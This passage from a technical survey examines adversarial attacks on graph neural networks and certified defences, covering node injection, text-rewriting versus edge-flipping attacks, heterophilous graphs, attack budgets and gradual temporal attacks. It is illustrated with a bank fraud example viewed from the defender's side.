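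$$\tilde p = \big[\,p_n + (1-p_n)\,x^{\tau}\,\big]^{\rho}$$

The published rule certifies a prediction if the winner leads the runner-up by more than $1/\tilde p - 1$. With $p_e = 0.8$ and $p_n = 0.9$, $\tilde p$ is 0.908 for ten nodes with five links each, so a lead of just over 10 percentage points is enough. If only edges were deleted, each with probability 0.8, about one copy in 70,000 would lose all 50.

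Lai and colleagues report certified accuracy of 72.9% on Cora-ML and 66.6% on Citeseer against ten such nodes injected after training. Edge deletion alone certified no predictions against three such nodes. The attack can't affect a network that ignores edges, and that network was 69.1% accurate on Cora-ML and 66.0% on Citeseer, so the certified results were 3.8 and 0.6 points higher.

Even this small gain probably doesn't come from citations at prediction time. Certifying any prediction requires $\tilde p$ to be above 0.5, so with ten injected nodes, the noise must isolate each one in more than 93.3% of the copies. The same noise applies to genuine nodes, so it isolates a paper with five links just as often, and one with 50 links in more than half of the copies. The paper's own words therefore determine the vote, as with AGNNCert on sparse graphs.

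To defend against poisoning, Lai and colleagues train a new model on each of 1,000 noisy copies of the graph. One version ignores a model's vote on a target if the noise isolated that target in the model's copy. This version certified 55.4% of papers on Cora-ML against ten injected nodes, compared with 35.1% when those votes were counted.

However, the theorem behind the 55.4% figure is wrong. It counts deleting the node at the other end of a hostile link as protection, but if that node is the target, the target also loses its vote. For example, one published setting uses $p_e = 0.1$ and $p_n = 0.9$. Suppose an attacker links ten new nodes directly to a paper with ten genuine links. In copies that keep the paper, each hostile link disappears with probability 0.91, so all ten disappear only 39% of the time. A classifier that one hostile link can fool will therefore give the wrong class a majority,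 yet the theorem certifies a unanimous clean vote against this attack.

The evasion certificate has a milder form of the same error. The injected nodes are isolated in at least a share $\tilde p$ of the copies, so the attack can change at most $1-\tilde p$ of the votes. A safe rule therefore requires the winner's share to exceed $1.5 - \tilde p$. In the example with $\tilde p = 0.908$, this threshold is 59.2% of the votes, compared with 55.1% under the published rule when there are two classes. The evasion results should therefore change little.

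The smoothed models also did well against an actual HAO attack. With 50 injected nodes on Cora-ML, an ordinary GCN's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.4%, while one smoothed model's fell only from 81.4% to 80.8%. But at that model's noise level, Lai and colleagues could not certify any predictions against even ten injected nodes. The evasion certificates used 100,000 randomised copies of the graph, whereas AGNNCert covers injected nodes without random sampling.

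### Robust to edges or robust to text

When nodes carry text, an attacker can change the text without changing any edges. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared text attacks with edge attacks in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, using ten graphs of papers, web pages, social-network users and products. They tested ordinary GNNs, GNN defences, and large language models that read a node's text along with information from its neighbours. In the main tests, the language model RoBERTa turned the text into features for the GNNs.

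For evasion, the structural attack flipped 20% of the edges, chosen to mislead an ordinary GCN. The text attack used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the text of 40% of the test nodes so that it fitted neither their true class nor, where possible, their neighbours' classes. The table shows accuracy on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science. SFT-neighbor is a Mistral-7B language model fine-tuned to classify a node from its text and the text of up to six neighbours. SFT-auto is the defence that Lei and colleagues propose.

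| Model | No attack | Edges flipped | Text rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.9% | 31.5% | 73.3% |
| GNNGuard | 83.0% | 83.0% | 47.1% |
| RUNG | 84.4% | 82.7% | 48.1% |
| SFT-neighbor | 87.8% | 86.0% | 51.5% |
| SFT-auto | 86.4% | 84.1% | 77.8% |

A model that used only each node's own text and misclassified every rewritten node would keep about 60% of its original accuracy. For GNNGuard that would be 49.8%, close to the 47.1% it scored. GNNGuard's resistance to edge flips therefore seems to come largely from ignoring neighbours, which may make it over-robust. The GCN can use reliable neighbours to correct for a node's misleading text, but this reliance also lets adversarial neighbours mislead it.

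The trade-off also depends on the graph. On PubMed, where the text contains most of the information the model needs, edge flips lowered the GCN's accuracy by only six points. On a graph of computer products, letting a language model read neighbours' text raised its accuracy on the clean graph from 77.2% to 89.7%, and edge flips reduced it to 82.4%.

Language models were more vulnerable than GNNs when the attacker rewrote the training text. Replacing the text of 80% of the training nodes on Citeseer lowered SFT-neighbor from 72.0% to 46.4%, while a GCN fell from 74.0% to 68.7%.

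SFT-auto tries to work out which kind of evidence to trust:

1. In training, the language model sees normal examples, examples whose text comes from a node of another class, and examples with no text of their own. It learns to label the second kind "text_attacked" and to classify the third from neighbours alone.
2. At prediction time, if the model labels a node "text_attacked", it discards the node's text and uses its neighbours.
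3. If more than half of a node's neighbours have a text similarity below 0.5, the model keeps the node's own text and removes the dissimilar neighbours.

SFT-auto needs at most 1.3 times as many training examples, and it runs the model a second time on suspicious nodes. It was much more balanced than the alternatives, but it lost some accuracy on clean graphs. On clean Cora it scored 83.3%, compared with 88.3% for SFT-neighbor. The same language model without neighbours scored 83.0%, so SFT-auto gained almost nothing from the edges.

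None of the attacks in these tests was designed against SFT-auto. An attacker who rewrote an account's text to match its new hostile neighbours might pass both checks. The structural results also depend on which text features the attacker assumes. A GCN on Cora that used features from MiniLM, a small language model, was 72.4% accurate after an attack computed on word counts and 63.0% accurate after one computed on MiniLM features.

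Without running an attack, a defender can find out which side of the trade-off a model is on by deleting all the edges in one test and blanking some of the text in another.

### Graphs where linked nodes differ

Defences that remove edges between dissimilar nodes assume that genuine neighbours are alike. Chen and colleagues rely on this assumption to prove that such pruning weakens injection attacks. In their model, two nodes of the same class have a similarity of 1, and two nodes of different classes have a similarity of $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Removing every edge with negative similarity deletes 10% of the genuine edges if 90% of them join nodes of the same class, but 90% in a heterophilous graph where only 10% do.

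One warning sign is that the defence removes a large share of the edges from a clean graph. GNNGuard, for example, deleted every edge in the Chameleon graph. Another is a large drop in accuracy on clean graphs. On a clean graph of Reddit users, Lei and colleagues measured an accuracy of 58.6% for GNNGuard and 67.8% for a GCN.

One alternative is to use only nodes an even number of steps away, as a model called EvenNet does. Suppose there are two classes and a share $h$ of each node's links go to its own class. Then the share of two-step paths that end in the starting node's class is

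$$h^2 + (1-h)^2$$

With two classes, the probability that a two-step neighbour shares a node's label is 82% at both $h = 0.9$ and $h = 0.1$, so the same model can work on homophilous and heterophilous graphs. At $h = 0.5$ the probability is 50%, and two-step neighbours give no information about the node's label.

Lei and colleagues tested EvenNet with a poisoning attack that cuts links within classes and adds links between them. On the Reddit graph, a GCN's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 52.8%, while EvenNet's rose from 63.2% to 68.7%. The attack changes edges according to class, so it probably left a pattern that EvenNet could use. An attack that flipped edges to make two-step neighbours misleading would be a better test.

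### What a percentage allows on a large graph

A budget of 1% of the edges is less strict on a larger graph because it allows more flips. The table uses the degree-plus-two rule to estimate how many nodes of average degree an attacker could target. The last row uses the Amazon product graph from AGNNCert's tests, which has about 60 million edges.

| Graph | Flips in a 1% budget | Nodes targeted | Share of all nodes |
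|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54 | 9 | 0.3% |
| OGB-arXiv | 11,662 | about 740 | 0.4% |
| Amazon products | about 600,000 | about 11,500 | 0.5% |

The share of nodes at risk hardly changes with graph size, so a percentage budget is a reasonable way to compare attacks on overall accuracy. It is a poor way to describe an attacker who wants to change the prediction for one account, because that attacker needs the same few links whether the graph has thousands of nodes or millions.

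A percentage budget can also allow more changes than any real attacker could make. In tests by Lei and colleagues, flipping 10% of the edges in OGB-arXiv lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73.3% to 52.2%. That is about 117,000 flips, which would cost over £230,000 at the £2 per link in the bank example.

Certificates have the opposite problem, because their radii are absolute numbers of edge changes. A certificate for twenty additions covers 0.25% of the edges in Cora-ML but only 0.00003% of those in the product graph, which is far below a percentage budget. Converting the budget into flips per attacker and per target shows both problems. Of the possible remedies, researchers have tested local limits most directly, but training with them brought only small gains on OGB-arXiv.

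### Small changes that accumulate

Most budgets limit a single attack on a single graph. In the bank example, the fraudster can add up to 12 new links at their own account every two weeks, or 312 over a year. The cost limit of 25 links doesn't renew in this way.

Research on graphs that change over time also limits when an attacker can act. *Spear and Shield* (2023) studies models that predict which nodes will interact next. Its attacker has a total budget of added edges, must match the timing of genuine edges, and can link only nodes that have been active recently. *LoReTTA* (2025) also allows deletions and requires the attack to preserve each node's degree distribution. Both set one budget for the whole history, so their limits don't describe an attacker whose budget renews every week.

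An attacker can also choose each change with later ones in mind. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) describes an early attack that picked changes separately for each snapshot of the graph, and a later one that summed gradients across snapshots. A defence tested only against the first kind may miss a slow attack whose early steps look harmless.

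A certificate can give warning of such an attack if the defender recalculates it after every update. Suppose the noise deletes edges with probability 0.8, a prediction starts with 95% of the votes, and the attacker adds one edge a week. In the worst case, each new edge leaves the winner with 80% of its previous share:

| Edges added so far | Winner's share of the votes | Certified against one more edge? |
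|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | Yes |
| 1 | 76.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 60.8% | No |
| 3 | 48.6% | The prediction may already have changed |

The prediction can't flip as long as each certificate covers the next week's changes, so the certificate will fail to cover a week's changes before the prediction flips. A defender who only compares each week's prediction with the last would notice nothing until the third edge. This guarantee holds only if the model and the node features stay the same. Retraining on the altered graph makes the earlier additions a poisoning attack.

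Honest customers also gain links, so their certificates will sometimes lapse, and the bank would have to review those accounts. The bank could also limit how many links accumulate by using only recent payments. With a four-week window, the fraudster could never have more than 24 of his own links in the graph at once, but the model would also lose older genuine payments.
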